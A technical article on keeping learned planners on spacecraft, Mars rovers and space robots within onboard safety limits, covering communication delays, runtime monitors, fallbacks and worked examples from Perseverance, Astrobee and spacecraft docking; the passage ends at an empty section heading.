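# Learned planners inside onboard safety limits, where correction from the ground comes too late

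## Why the ground cannot correct in time, and what surrounds a learned planner

A learned planner is a software component, trained on data or in simulation, that chooses routes, waypoints, schedules or manoeuvres for a vehicle. Spacecraft, planetary rovers and some robots on Earth can carry one. On any of these vehicles, a wrong action can do harm before people notice it and get a correction back, so protection against such actions has to be on board.

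The second time is the sum of the time it takes for a report to reach the ground, for somebody to read it and decide what to do, for the next chance to transmit to arrive, and for the command to travel back. Most accounts quote the signal delay, which is the only part that money cannot shorten, but it is often not the largest part.

### Twenty-five minutes, and then the waiting

Mars is on average about 225 million km from Earth, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs NASA's Mars rovers. Radio signals travel 300,000 km a second, so a message takes about 12.5 minutes to arrive, and a report and its reply take about 25. The round trip varies from roughly 6 minutes to about 45 as the planets move.

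In a 25-minute signal round trip, the Perseverance rover would cover 50 metres at 120 metres an hour, which JPL gave as a top speed it might reach. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports 31,857 metres of autonomous driving in just under 344 hours, an average of 92.67 metres an hour, or about 39 metres per round trip. The wheels can manage about 150 metres an hour, according to JPL's *Mobility*, so the most the rover could cover is about 63 metres.

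Thirty-nine metres is nearly twice the limit for wheel slip in the rover's design specification. Maimone and colleagues report that the rover can still free itself after its wheels have turned through 20 metres without moving it forward, which takes 13 minutes at the average driving rate. If the wheels start to spin in loose sand, the first sign of trouble reaches Earth when the rover has used nearly all of that allowance, and a stop command sent immediately arrives 12 minutes after the allowance has run out. So the rover has to measure its own slip, by comparing successive camera images, and stop itself.

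Even this understates the delay, because nobody watches a live feed. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) explains that contact opportunities are so few that operators must give the rover its instructions for one or more Martian days, or sols, at a time. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) puts the ground team's planning shift at 6.5 hours on average. Perseverance's longest drive in a single sol was 411.7 metres, which takes about four and a half hours at its average speed, less time than the team typically needs to write one plan.

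Some communication gaps last for weeks. Every two years the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and NASA stops sending commands because hot gas from the Sun's corona could corrupt them and lead to "unexpected behaviors", in JPL's words. Thompson (2025), in *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4750-4762*, describes how the Curiosity rover's team prepared for the conjunction from 27 December 2025 to 20 January 2026 by sending up a plan for 25 sols a couple of weeks ahead and driving the rover to a safe parking spot. A proposed lander on Jupiter's moon Europa would be out of contact for more than 42 of every 84 hours, with a battery that lasts about 30 days. Wall (2026), in *Without a single command from the ground*, reports that the asteroid-mining company AstroForge plans a 2027 mission that receives no commands after it separates from its rocket.

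Correction from the ground can come too late even over short distances. A signal reaches a satellite 500 km overhead in under two thousandths of a second, but a ground station sees that satellite for perhaps ten minutes per pass. If the satellite is turning at one degree a second toward a direction in which sunlight would damage its camera, and the camera points 10 degrees away from it, the operators have ten seconds to act, assuming they are in contact. A car at 108 km an hour travels 60 metres in the two seconds a remote driver might need to make sense of the picture. Even people aboard may have little time to act. When a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, the crew had 4 to 6 seconds to recover. A Mars rover is fairly easy to protect in this respect because it is slow and can stop and wait on firm ground, which a spacecraft in orbit cannot do.

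### The layers between an intention and a motor

How quickly a bad decision causes harm depends on where in the vehicle's control system the decision is made. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical control stack, in which each layer makes the instruction it receives more specific.

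| Layer | What it hands down | On a rover, for instance |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and mission manager | Goals and requirements | Study the outcrop to the north |
| Mission planner | Tasks | Drive there, then photograph it |
| Task execution | Requests for routes | Find a way from here to the outcrop |
| Guidance or path planner | Waypoints | A chain of points on the ground |
| Trajectory planning | Position or attitude commands | Follow this arc to the next point |
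| Low-level control | Thrust, wheel or motor commands | Turn the left front wheel at this speed |

Measurements flow from the lower layers to the upper ones: how far the vehicle has strayed from its path, when it will arrive, and which tasks it has completed. Each layer uses them to adjust its next command. The lower layers run much faster than the upper ones. Perseverance's software samples its motor currents 64 times a second, while a new plan from Earth takes most of a working day.

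A learned planner sits in the upper or middle layers. Hobbs and colleagues flew one in low orbit on a CubeSat (a small standardised satellite). Their neural network chose the attitudes the satellite should turn to, and conventional software underneath carried out the turns. A learned controller sits at the bottom and sets thruster, wheel or motor commands directly. The University of Würzburg has demonstrated one that commands a satellite's reaction wheels and magnetorquers, the spinning wheels and electromagnets that rotate it. Names in the literature can be misleading. Hobbs and colleagues call their network a "neural network control system", but it is a planner because it outputs waypoints.

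A good flight record for a learned controller is weak evidence about a learned planner, and vice versa, because their errors affect the vehicle differently. A controller's bad command reaches the motor at once. A planner's bad waypoint first passes through layers that can limit how the vehicle follows it, which allows more time. But its consequences may also be minutes away, so a check on the vehicle's present state would not detect them.

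Both kinds of network are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error over thousands to millions of simulated runs, guided by a numerical reward. Once trained, the network is typically small, fixed and deterministic, so the same observation always produces the same output. The main worry is that nobody can tell by inspecting the network what it will do in a situation unlike those it was trained or tested on, which engineers call out of distribution. Every simulation leaves something out, so the network may meet such situations in operation.

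A search-based planner builds a plan using written rules and search, with no training. An engineer can trace why it placed each item where it did.

Where a planner runs also affects whether people can check its decisions before the vehicle moves. In December 2025, JPL used a learned planner on the ground, Anthropic's vision-language model Claude, to choose the waypoints for two Perseverance drives. Engineers ran the drive commands through a virtual replica of the rover, verifying more than 500,000 telemetry variables, before sending them to Mars. When a planner runs on board, the vehicle acts on its decisions without waiting for that check.

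### Perseverance's Onboard Planner

The most thoroughly documented planner now working on another planet, aboard the Perseverance rover, is search-based, but it is a useful comparison because its designers had to solve much of the same problem. Before October 2023, operators commanded the rover with fixed sequences. A master sequence started each block of activity at a time the operators had chosen, and people on Earth checked beforehand that the whole day's activities respected the rover's constraints.

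Operators on Earth cannot predict exactly how long a drive will take or how cold a motor will be, and with fixed start times, an activity that overran could cancel the next one and whatever depended on it. They therefore assumed durations long enough that this happened in fewer than one plan in a hundred. Gaines and colleagues report that a study of Curiosity's campaigns found blocks of activity finished more than 20% early on average. The rover then stayed awake and idle, using energy, until the next start time.

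The Onboard Planner moves the timing decisions to Mars. Operators now send a file that lists the activities, their predicted energy and duration, their dependencies on one another, and limits such as the lowest permissible battery charge. The software takes the activities in order of priority. For each one, it finds the time intervals that satisfy the constraints, checks whether the necessary heating and the rover's periods of sleep also fit, and schedules the activity if possible. This greedy algorithm does not look ahead or revisit earlier choices, so it can miss a schedule that a more thorough search would find. But it needs little computation, which is important on a 133 MHz processor that about 90 software tasks share. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) reports that a scheduling cycle takes six seconds on average.

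A separate program, running about once a second, carries out the schedule. It can start an activity early if the rover is idle, delay one that is not ready, and veto one that has waited too long. Larger surprises, such as an activity that fails or ends much earlier than planned, trigger a new schedule. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the planner had executed 384 plans over 656 sols by 25 September 2025.

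The planner does not learn, but it has considerable authority, since it decides when the rover sleeps and when its motors are heated. Its designers also set limits on it. It cannot change the windows reserved for communication with Earth, and it cannot perform an activity itself, only start a sequence of the kind that operators have always used. Its requests to shut down or wake up go to the same software task that handles such requests from the ground and are subject to the same checks.

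### Fault protection and safe mode

The rover's fault protection sits beneath the Onboard Planner and consists of the software and hardware that detect faults and respond to them. It includes monitors for power draw, battery charge and temperature, checks that two activities do not claim the same resource, and checks on the health of the software itself. Gaines points out that these are the same protections that guard against human command errors, with a few additional monitors for battery charge and faults in the plan. A temperature limit, for example, works the same way whether an engineer or an algorithm wrote the command, which is a large part of the case that a learned planner could fly at all.

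A spacecraft's traditional last resort is safe mode, which maintains power, safe temperatures and communication while the craft waits for instructions. The craft typically turns its solar panels toward the Sun and contacts Earth.

Safe mode, the standard response to trouble on a spacecraft, does not always save it. NASA's MAVEN orbiter passed behind Mars on 6 December 2025 with all its subsystems working normally, and no signal came back when it emerged. Fragments of telemetry in recordings from NASA's antennas indicated that the craft was in safe mode and rotating unusually fast, at 2.7 revolutions a minute according to CBS News. A review board concluded that the rotation had caused the batteries to drain, and in June 2026 NASA declared the craft unrecoverable, with the root cause still under investigation. Learned planning played no part in the loss, but the trouble began while the craft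 was out of contact with the ground.

### One decision, from planner to rollback

Engineers surround a planner that nobody can fully predict with a safety envelope, which consists of the limits the vehicle must stay within and the monitor, override and fallback that enforce them. Bounding an untrusted component this way during operation is called runtime assurance.

The CubeSat of Hobbs and colleagues, for example, had to point a sensor in a given direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. In orbit, the network did this by itself, giving up accurate pointing as the Sun drew near. The failure described next is hypothetical.

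The planner reads the satellite's attitude and the Sun's direction and outputs a new attitude, but this time the turn would sweep the sensor across the Sun. The monitor, which is independent of the planner, checks the satellite's state and the proposed command against the 45-degree limit, perhaps by projecting the motion some seconds ahead. It detects a coming violation, and this detection is called a trip. The override then keeps the planner's original command from reaching the layers below, either by replacing it or by altering it just enough to make it safe. If it replaces the command, control passes to the fallback, a trusted behaviour such as a conventional pointing controller, an escape manoeuvre or safe mode.

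The monitor must trip while the fallback can still keep the vehicle within its limits. The states from which the fallback can do this form the recoverable set, and the vehicle leaves that set well before it crosses a limit. Suppose the satellite is swinging towards the Sun at one degree per second and its wheels can slow it by 0.05 degrees per second every second. It needs 10 degrees to stop. At 50 degrees from the Sun it is still inside its limit, but it can no longer stop before crossing it.

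The monitor also has to be actually independent of the planner. If both take the Sun's direction from the same faulty sensor, that one fault makes both fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Once the satellite is safe, somebody has to decide what should run next. Rollback means returning to an earlier plan, model, software version or way of operating that is known to work. It is slower than the fallback, which acts within seconds, and it often has to wait for people. Perseverance's operators, for example, can still go back to the old fixed sequences.

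### Where the idea of a simple guardian came from

An arrangement in which a simple component guards a complex one is called Simplex. Its developers first intended it to let feedback control and radar systems accept new software or hardware safely while running, even if the new part had faults. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, make the case for using it more widely in industry and defence. Factory managers could be reluctant to change old code because one bug could halt production. The usual protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority result, which led to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If only a minority of the computers are upgraded, the others outvote the improvement, but if a majority are upgraded, a bug in the new version can determine the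 result.

They addressed this by no longer requiring redundant components to agree. Two components can behave quite differently as long as both meet the same requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep a passenger alive. They also divided the states of a plant into operational states, mishap states in which damage or injury occurs, and hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the distance from operational to mishap states, and a safety device acts within that margin.

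The usual reference for the general principle is Lui Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes its design, known as Simplex, as one that switches between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance controller, so that the system keeps the safety of the first while gaining the features of the second. Foo, in a lecture of the same title, summarises Sha's view that building components in diverse ways can raise or lower reliability depending on the architecture, and that a simple, reliable core that secures the critical functions matters most. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still proposes a Simplex layer for cars and drones that use large language and vision models.

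Sorting a list shows why the principle is attractive. Any program, however obscure, can sort the list as long as the result is checked. If the result is wrong, a slow method that has been proved correct sorts the list again. The final answer is then always right, and the slow method sets the worst possible speed. This works because the original list is still there after a bad sort. Recovery is harder for a vehicle, because a planner's bad command may already have moved it, and the fallback has to start from wherever that left it.

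## Deciding what the learned planner may decide

The best time to catch a bad plan is before the vehicle acts on it. How much engineers can catch then depends on the planner's authority, meaning how far its output gets before something else can reject it. Most designs fit one of four levels of authority.

| Level | What the learned component produces | What can stop a bad output before the vehicle acts |
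|---|---|---|
| Reviewed proposal | A route or schedule, made on the ground | People and a simulation, with hours to spare |
| Suggestion | A starting guess or a ranking, made on board | A conventional optimiser or collision checker |
| Waypoint | The next point or attitude to reach | The monitor, before a conventional controller carries it out |
| Actuator command | Thrust, wheel or motor commands | The monitor, within one cycle of the control loop |

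The last level is for learned controllers, but a designer can also choose to put a network there. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a review of large pretrained models in space robots, sorts systems similarly. When a model selects a complete skill, such as grasping a handle, conventional software makes the moment-to-moment corrections. If the model instead issues one motion command after another, its computing time becomes part of the robot's reaction time.

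### Claude's two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove along waypoints that Claude had chosen on Earth. Human drivers normally choose the waypoints, usually placing them no more than 100 metres apart. They do it carefully because a bad route can strand a rover permanently, as happened to Spirit when it got stuck in sand in 2009.

According to JPL, Claude worked from overhead images taken by HiRISE, a high-resolution camera orbiting Mars, and from slope data in digital elevation models. Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet* adds that the engineers gave the model data and experience from years of driving, which it needed before it could plot waypoints effectively. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, joined ten-metre segments into a path, and criticised and revised its own waypoints. It wrote the commands in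 Rover Markup Language, which JPL developed for an earlier Mars mission.

The engineers then ran the commands through the simulation the mission uses every day. It modelled more than 500,000 variables to project the rover's positions and predict hazards along the route. The engineers also reviewed the plans and made small changes. Anthropic describes one of these changes, at a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did. The drivers split that part of the route more precisely than Claude had.

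JPL describes Claude as using the same imagery and data that human planners rely on, which cannot be quite right if the drivers had images that Claude lacked. This matters because a reviewer who works from the same images as the planner will tend to miss the same ripples, whereas these reviewers had a second, better source.

During the drives, the rover's conventional self-driving software, AutoNav, was responsible for avoiding obstacles. AutoNav is a search-based planner that photographs the terrain while the rover moves, builds a 3D map of hazards and plots a course between waypoints. By October 2026 Perseverance had used it for more than 90% of its total distance, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* includes an animation of the paths that AutoNav compared from moment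 to moment on 10 December. AutoNav could choose only paths inside "keep-in zones", which appear on the map in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*. The same map shows that human drivers set the first stretch of that day's route, using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead.

The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time they spend planning routes.

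People on Earth checked both plans before sending them, so these drives did not test a safety envelope working alone. Without the correction at the ripples, AutoNav might have steered clear of them, or the slip check might have stopped the rover in time, but we don't know. The drives do show that a general-purpose model can produce routes that experienced drivers accept after minor edits, though two drives are a small sample even for that conclusion.

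### A starting guess for Astrobee

No human reviews an onboard planner's output, but a conventional algorithm can still make the final decision. Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, 30 centimetres wide, that flies inside the International Space Station by blowing cabin air through twelve thrusters. To move, it needs a trajectory that specifies its position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate at each instant, along with the forces and torques that produce them. The trajectory must obey the laws of motion, stay within speed and thrust limits, and keep a minimum distance from obstacles, while using as little control effort as possible.

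This problem is hard because it is not convex. In a convex problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best there is, and fast methods find it reliably. An obstacle spoils this, since passing on the left and passing on the right may each be better than any slight variation. Sequential convex programming deals with the difficulty by solving a series of easier problems:

1. Start from a reference trajectory x̄, such as a straight line to the goal.
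2. Replace each curved constraint f(x) ≤ 0 with a linear approximation around the reference, f(x̄) + f′(x̄)(x − x̄) ≤ 0.
3. Solve the resulting convex problem, with penalties for breaking a constraint or moving too far from the reference, where the approximation is poor.
4. Reject the answer if it strays too far or if the approximation turns out to be inaccurate. Otherwise, make it the new reference and repeat until the trajectory settles.

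Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025), in *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, changed only the solver's starting point. They solved about 13,000 simulated problems in advance and trained a small neural network to predict the solver's answers. The network takes 20 numbers describing the start, the goal and an obstacle, and outputs 76 coefficients that define a smooth curve for each part of the trajectory. The solver starts from these curves instead of a straight line, and it still enforces the constraints.

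On 13 February 2025 they tried this aboard the station in a session of 18 trajectories with virtual obstacles. Astrobee solved each problem twice, starting once from a straight line and once from the network's guess. The table gives the average number of solver iterations and the time they took.

| Kind of motion | From a straight line | From the network's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 2,096 (8.3 s) | 2,357 (8.9 s) |
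| With rotation | 634 (2.6 s) | 254 (1.1 s) |
| Obstacles like those in training | 4,182 (14.3 s) | 2,106 (7.0 s) |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 2,855 (11.2 s) | 3,065 (12.7 s) |

Unfamiliar obstacles are the most informative case for safety. Most of the network's guesses there were infeasible, and some went straight through the obstacle. The robot could have collided if it had followed these guesses directly. Instead, the solver had to repair them, which made planning 1.5 seconds slower on average than starting from a straight line.

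The guess can still influence the result. Banerjee and colleagues describe the final trajectories as the same from either starting point, but the trajectories' average costs differ when there are obstacles. With familiar obstacles, the average cost was 0.39 from the network's guess and 0.57 from a straight line, while with unfamiliar ones it was 0.65 from the network's guess and 0.58 from a straight line. A solver of this kind finds a local optimum, so a poor guess may lead it to a trajectory that meets the constraints but wastes effort.

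The constraints also need an accurate position estimate to protect the robot. In parts of the station module with few visual features, Astrobee's position estimate drifted even when its planned trajectory was optimal. The team therefore added logic to abort a run and let operators take over by remote control, which is possible in low orbit but not on Mars.

### Ranking a rover's paths

MLNav puts a learned component inside a search-based planner for Mars rovers. It builds on ENav, the path planner in Perseverance's AutoNav. At each step, ENav considers 1,694 possible paths, each about six metres long. A path consists of one of 14 turns on the spot, then one of 11 three-metre arcs, then one of 11 more. An algorithm called Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE) checks whether the rover can follow a path without hitting anything. ACE runs once every 25 centimetres, or 24 times per path, and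 each run takes 12 milliseconds on a processor similar to the rover's. Checking one path takes about 0.29 seconds, so checking all of them separately would take about eight minutes.

Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues (2020) explain in *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* that, to save time, ENav ranks the paths by estimated driving time and roughness before running ACE on them from the top of the list. On rocky ground the highest-ranked paths may all be unsafe, and the rover may have to stop while the search continues.

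*MLNav* (Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2022) improved the ranking with a neural network trained on 9,500 simulated terrain maps to predict ACE's decision at every point, for eight headings. The network was 95% accurate on maps held out of training. Its predictions move paths that are probably safe up the list, but ACE must still approve a path before the rover drives it. A wrong prediction therefore wastes checks, but it cannot get an unsafe path approved unless ACE is also wrong.

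In simulations on 1,500 terrains, no run violated a safety constraint, and every run that failed either timed out or found no path. On difficult terrain, the average number of ACE runs per planning cycle fell from 377 with ordinary ENav to 283 with MLNav, while the share of runs that reached the goal hardly changed, at 72.5% against 69.9%. When both planners could stop at the first safe path, the averages were 216 for ENav and 90 for MLNav. MLNav can use the saved computation to consider a more varied set of paths, which raised its success rate to 78.8%. Looking nine metres ahead instead of six lowered the rate to 59.9%, probably because errors in the terrain map and in predicted wheel slip grow with distance.

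Daftry and colleagues also simulated two stretches of real terrain that Perseverance had crossed in 2021. The number of ACE runs fell from 284 with ENav to 43 with MLNav on one stretch, and from 271 to 28 on the other. They base their claim of a tenfold reduction on these results, but much of the drop probably comes from the settings, since ENav's figures are close to its default minimum of 275 runs and MLNav ran without a minimum. On easy synthetic terrain, with the minimum removed for both, learning roughly halved the number, from 74 to 39. The network took 125 milliseconds, but on a newer processor meant to stand in for future space computers.

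### What the checker cannot see

A suggestion can pass ACE's check and still be unsafe, because ACE checks geometry and flat sand can trap a wheel. In *Learning to Drive on Mars*, Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 45 kilometres of Perseverance's driving to predict wheel slip from camera images, and added its scores to ENav's map on a test rover on Earth. The score for each patch of ground is the larger of the median predicted slip and the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the prediction, so a patch scores high if it looks slippery or if the network is unsure about it. A high score counts against a path or rules it out, and ACE still checks the clearance.

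If this network misses a patch of sand, the rover still has the geometric checks it had before. If it raises a false alarm, the rover may take a detour or find no path at all. The network often misses hazards, identifying about 70% of the hazardous points in Martian data kept out of training. The tests on the physical rover used mostly flat ground with large rocks, which a geometric planner can already detect, so they don't show whether the system would steer a moving rover around sand.

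*OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026) gives the learned model more influence. A vision-language model scores every pixel of one camera image against a written description of passable terrain, and a conventional planner uses the scores as a map of how fast the rover can go. The planner finds the quickest route, but all its information about the ground ahead comes from the model. If the model scores loose sand as firm ground, the planner will plan a route across it. Conventional software that runs after a learned model can catch the model's errors only if it has information from another source.

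A language model can introduce the same kind of error when it interprets instructions. Wang and colleagues describe OrbitTAMP, in which a language model turns an operator's words into a mission specification and an optimiser computes the manoeuvres. Two rounds of automatic correction raised the share of exactly correct specifications from 75% to 88% on 100 commands. But a well-formed specification can still misstate what the operator meant, and the optimiser then computes manoeuvres for the wrong mission.

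### Waypoints and motor commands

The conventional software beneath a waypoint planner does little to protect against a bad waypoint. A pointing controller will turn a telescope towards the Sun as accurately as towards a star. The learned planner that Hobbs and colleagues flew on a CubeSat had the authority to set waypoints. A rover is better protected, because AutoNav can stop it from driving through a rock on the way to a badly chosen waypoint. If a vehicle's lower layers do not sense its surroundings, the monitor has to.

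The monitor also has to keep working after the vehicle accepts a command. Wang and colleagues make this point about SpaceMind, which combines a vision-language model with ready-made skills. In tests with a ground robot, it succeeded in all six rendezvous runs and four of six search-and-approach runs, but one of its six inspection runs ended in a collision.

Actuator commands are dangerous because no lower layer can soften them, and slow computation adds to the danger. One learned policy in the review that controls a robot on Earth pauses for 0.95 seconds to compute, then carries out two seconds of movements. By the end, the robot is acting on an observation almost three seconds old.

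Giving a planner more authority does not necessarily improve its performance either. In a simulation of a robot arm, a decision model called Jev completed none of 20 attempts when it chose motor torques directly, and 9 of 20 when it chose among ready-made skills with help from an external simulation. The improvement could have come from the skills, the external simulation, or both.

### Choosing a level

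Engineers can set the level separately for each decision. On 10 December, a learned planner generated Perseverance's waypoints, a search-based planner found its paths around rocks, and people planned the start of its route. Engineers can narrow the choice in four steps.

1. Estimate the time to harm, counted from a bad output to the moment when the fallback can no longer prevent damage. If it is longer than a full exchange with the ground, or if the vehicle can wait safely until people have looked, use a reviewed proposal. A parked rover's route for the next day qualifies. A turn that would point a satellite's camera at the Sun in ten seconds does not.
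2. Ask whether the vehicle can undo the action. A rover can usually back away from a rock, but it cannot recover spent propellant or repair a burned sensor. If the action is irreversible and no onboard check covers the hazard, leave the decision to people, even if the vehicle has to wait for them.
3. Compare the time it takes to check a proposal with the time it takes to produce a good one by conventional means. If checking is much faster, uses independent information and finishes well within the time to harm, let the planner make suggestions. ACE needs 0.29 seconds to check one path and could need minutes to search them all. If no such check exists, allow waypoints only where a monitor can trip early enough for the fallback to work. Actuator commands require the same of a monitor that keeps pace with the control loop.
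4. Work out what the vehicle loses when the monitor or checker refuses the planner's output. Astrobee would lose a few seconds by starting from a straight line, and Perseverance might lose a day's drive. Where refusal is this cheap, the limits can be strict and the planner needs little authority. A spacecraft in the middle of a landing cannot stop and wait, so refusing its planner helps only if a conventional controller can finish the landing.

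These steps lead to different decisions for two hazards on the same drive. A rock in the rover's path needs a response within seconds or minutes, but the rover can stop or back away, ACE can check each alternative, and a refusal causes only a short delay. A learned component can therefore suggest the way around it. Sand ripples can trap the rover permanently, and ACE does not detect slippery ground. Choosing a route between the ripples can wait until the drivers on Earth have looked at the pictures, so they should make that choice.

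## Turning hazards into limits with enough margin to recover

A monitor compares measurements with numbers, so "do not hit the target" is no use to it until somebody has turned the instruction into distances and speeds. Engineers can do this in four steps:

1. List the ways the vehicle could come to harm, and the faults that could lead there.
2. Write each hazard as a limit on something the vehicle can measure.
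3. Decide which limits are hard, meaning that the vehicle must never cross them, and which are preferences that it may give up at a price.
4. Shrink the permitted region until the fallback can recover the vehicle from every state inside it.

### From hazards to numbers

People who list hazards from memory forget some of them. Systems Theoretic Process Analysis makes the search more systematic by examining the commands that pass between the parts of a system. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) applied it to an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a crewed one and has a learned controller inside runtime assurance. They started from the accidents they wanted to prevent, identified the hazards that could lead to them, and wrote safety constraints. Then they looked for commands that could be unsafe and the circumstances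 that could produce them. In a docking, for example, a braking command might come too late because a computer is slow or a range reading is wrong.

*Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) defines nine limits for a simulated spacecraft that inspects another by flying around it. A learned controller commanded the inspecting spacecraft's thrusters and reaction wheels.

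| Hazard | Limit |
|---|---|
| Collision | Centres at least 15 m apart |
| Approaching too fast | Speed at most 0.2 m/s, plus 0.0077 m/s per metre of distance |
| Losing thrust near the target | No collision during the next 500 s of drifting |
| Wandering off | At most 800 m from the target |
| Moving too fast along any axis | At most 5 m/s |
| Rotating too fast about any axis | At most 2 degrees per second |
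| Blinding the sensor | Sensor at least 40 degrees from the Sun |
| Overheating | At most 10 °C on one side of the craft |
| Flat battery | At least 1 kJ of charge |

The filter, which adjusted unsafe commands, could never relax the collision limit, but it could relax the others when they conflicted, at a very large mathematical penalty. Controllers trained and tested without the filter broke at least one limit in 4.7% of time steps, against 0.2% for those trained and tested with it. The filter eliminated collision violations. The unfiltered craft never exceeded the 5 m/s limits, but the filtered one sometimes did, because the filter relaxed less important limits to keep the craft within more important ones.

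A real mission would probably need more than one hard limit, because a flat battery can end a mission, as the loss of MAVEN showed, and so can a collision.

### Within the limits and already lost

A spacecraft closing on a docking target at 0.2 m/s, with thrusters that can slow it by 0.01 m/s each second, needs 2 metres to stop. If it is still moving at 0.2 m/s one metre away, it hasn't collided yet, but it will hit the target at 0.14 m/s even under full braking. It has already left the recoverable set, the states from which it can still stop in time. That set must also leave room for any disturbance the engineers expect.

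For straight-line braking, a formula gives the edge of this set. Dunlap and colleagues replaced their 15-metre limit with a limit on closing speed, √(2a(d − 15)), where d is the distance between centres in metres and a is the braking available even in the worst case. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) used 0.078 m/s² for learned controllers tested on quadrotors imitating spacecraft. One newton of thrust would give the paper's 12 kg craft 0.083 m/s². The difference matches the strongest acceleration that orbital motion could cause within the craft's permitted distance of 1,000 metres and speed of 1 m/s.

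Rotation is harder to reduce to a formula. Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, start with a small set of states in which a backup controller provably keeps the craft's line of sight within its limit indefinitely. This set may be too small for useful work, so they enlarge it by prediction. About ten times a second, the software computes where the desired command could take the craft, and where the backup could take it from there. It allows the command if every predicted state respects the limit and the final ones all lie in the small set. They tested this on a ground platform while a person gave potentially unsafe commands by joystick, and each check took about a millisecond.

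These predictions have to include everything the craft might do, even if that makes them too large. The recoverable set, however, can't be even slightly too large, because it would then contain states from which the vehicle is lost. *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (2024) therefore requires an exact calculation or an approximation that stays inside the true set.

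The set also depends on the fallback. If the fallback is to switch off the thrusters and drift, a craft heading straight for its target at 0.2 m/s from ten metres away will hit it, even though it has plenty of room to brake. *Successive Convexification for Passively-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous on Near Rectilinear Halo Orbit* (2025) therefore works backwards from the forbidden region around a lunar space station to find the states from which drifting would lead into it within a chosen period, and keeps the approach path out of those states.

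The length of the period matters because orbital motion can bring a drifting craft back. Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues used 500 seconds for their limit, which is only about a twelfth of an orbit. During training, they separately penalised the controller for finishing its inspection on a path that would hit the target within two days.

### Stopping short of a docking target

The 2-metre stopping distance leaves out the time the craft takes to react and any error in its position estimate. Suppose that 3 seconds pass between a measurement and full braking, and that the estimate can be wrong by 0.5 metres. For closing speed v, delay t, braking a and position error e, the distance needed is:

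vt + v²/(2a) + e = 0.6 + 2.0 + 0.5 = 3.1 metres

This assumes the planner holds the craft's speed constant during the delay. If it can accelerate towards the target at 0.01 m/s², the craft covers 0.645 metres during the delay and reaches 0.23 m/s. It then needs 2.645 metres to brake, so the total rises to about 3.8 metres. Most of the increase comes from braking, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

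Now suppose one of the craft's four equal braking thrusters, which sit at the corners of a square, fails. The software has to shut down the diagonally opposite thruster to keep the craft from turning. With two braking thrusters left, braking falls by half, to 0.005 m/s², while the forward thrusters still work normally.

| | Planner holds its speed | Planner may accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| All thrusters working | 3.1 m | 3.8 m |
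| One braking thruster lost | 5.1 m | 6.4 m |

The figures rest on several other assumptions:

- The target stays still, the approach is a straight line, and the distance is the gap between the nearest surfaces.
- The speed estimate is exact. If the true speed were 10% higher, the 3.1 metres would become about 3.6.
- The delay and position error are the largest possible values, and the delay includes any time spent identifying a failed thruster.
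- Braking is constant once it starts, and there is enough fuel for it.
- The craft follows its commands exactly. Wang and colleagues would add an allowance for tracking error.
- Orbital motion is negligible. In low orbit it would push the craft sideways at up to about 0.0004 m/s², which is 4% of normal braking.

The craft has to respect the 6.4-metre limit before any thruster fails. If it uses the 3.8-metre limit until then, a failure at 5 metres may come too late for it to stop. *A Comparative Study of MINLP and MPVC Formulations* (2025) calls a path actively safe if the remaining thrusters can still avoid a collision after a partial failure. The search-based planner in *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics* (2016) applies the same idea by requiring that an escape manoeuvre be available from every point on its path.

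Planning for one failed thruster may not be enough. Five thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it approached the International Space Station in June 2024, and The Space Review reports that it could no longer fully control its movement. Starliner was not using a learned planner. The mission regained control before docking, but in February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

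### Limits that build up slowly

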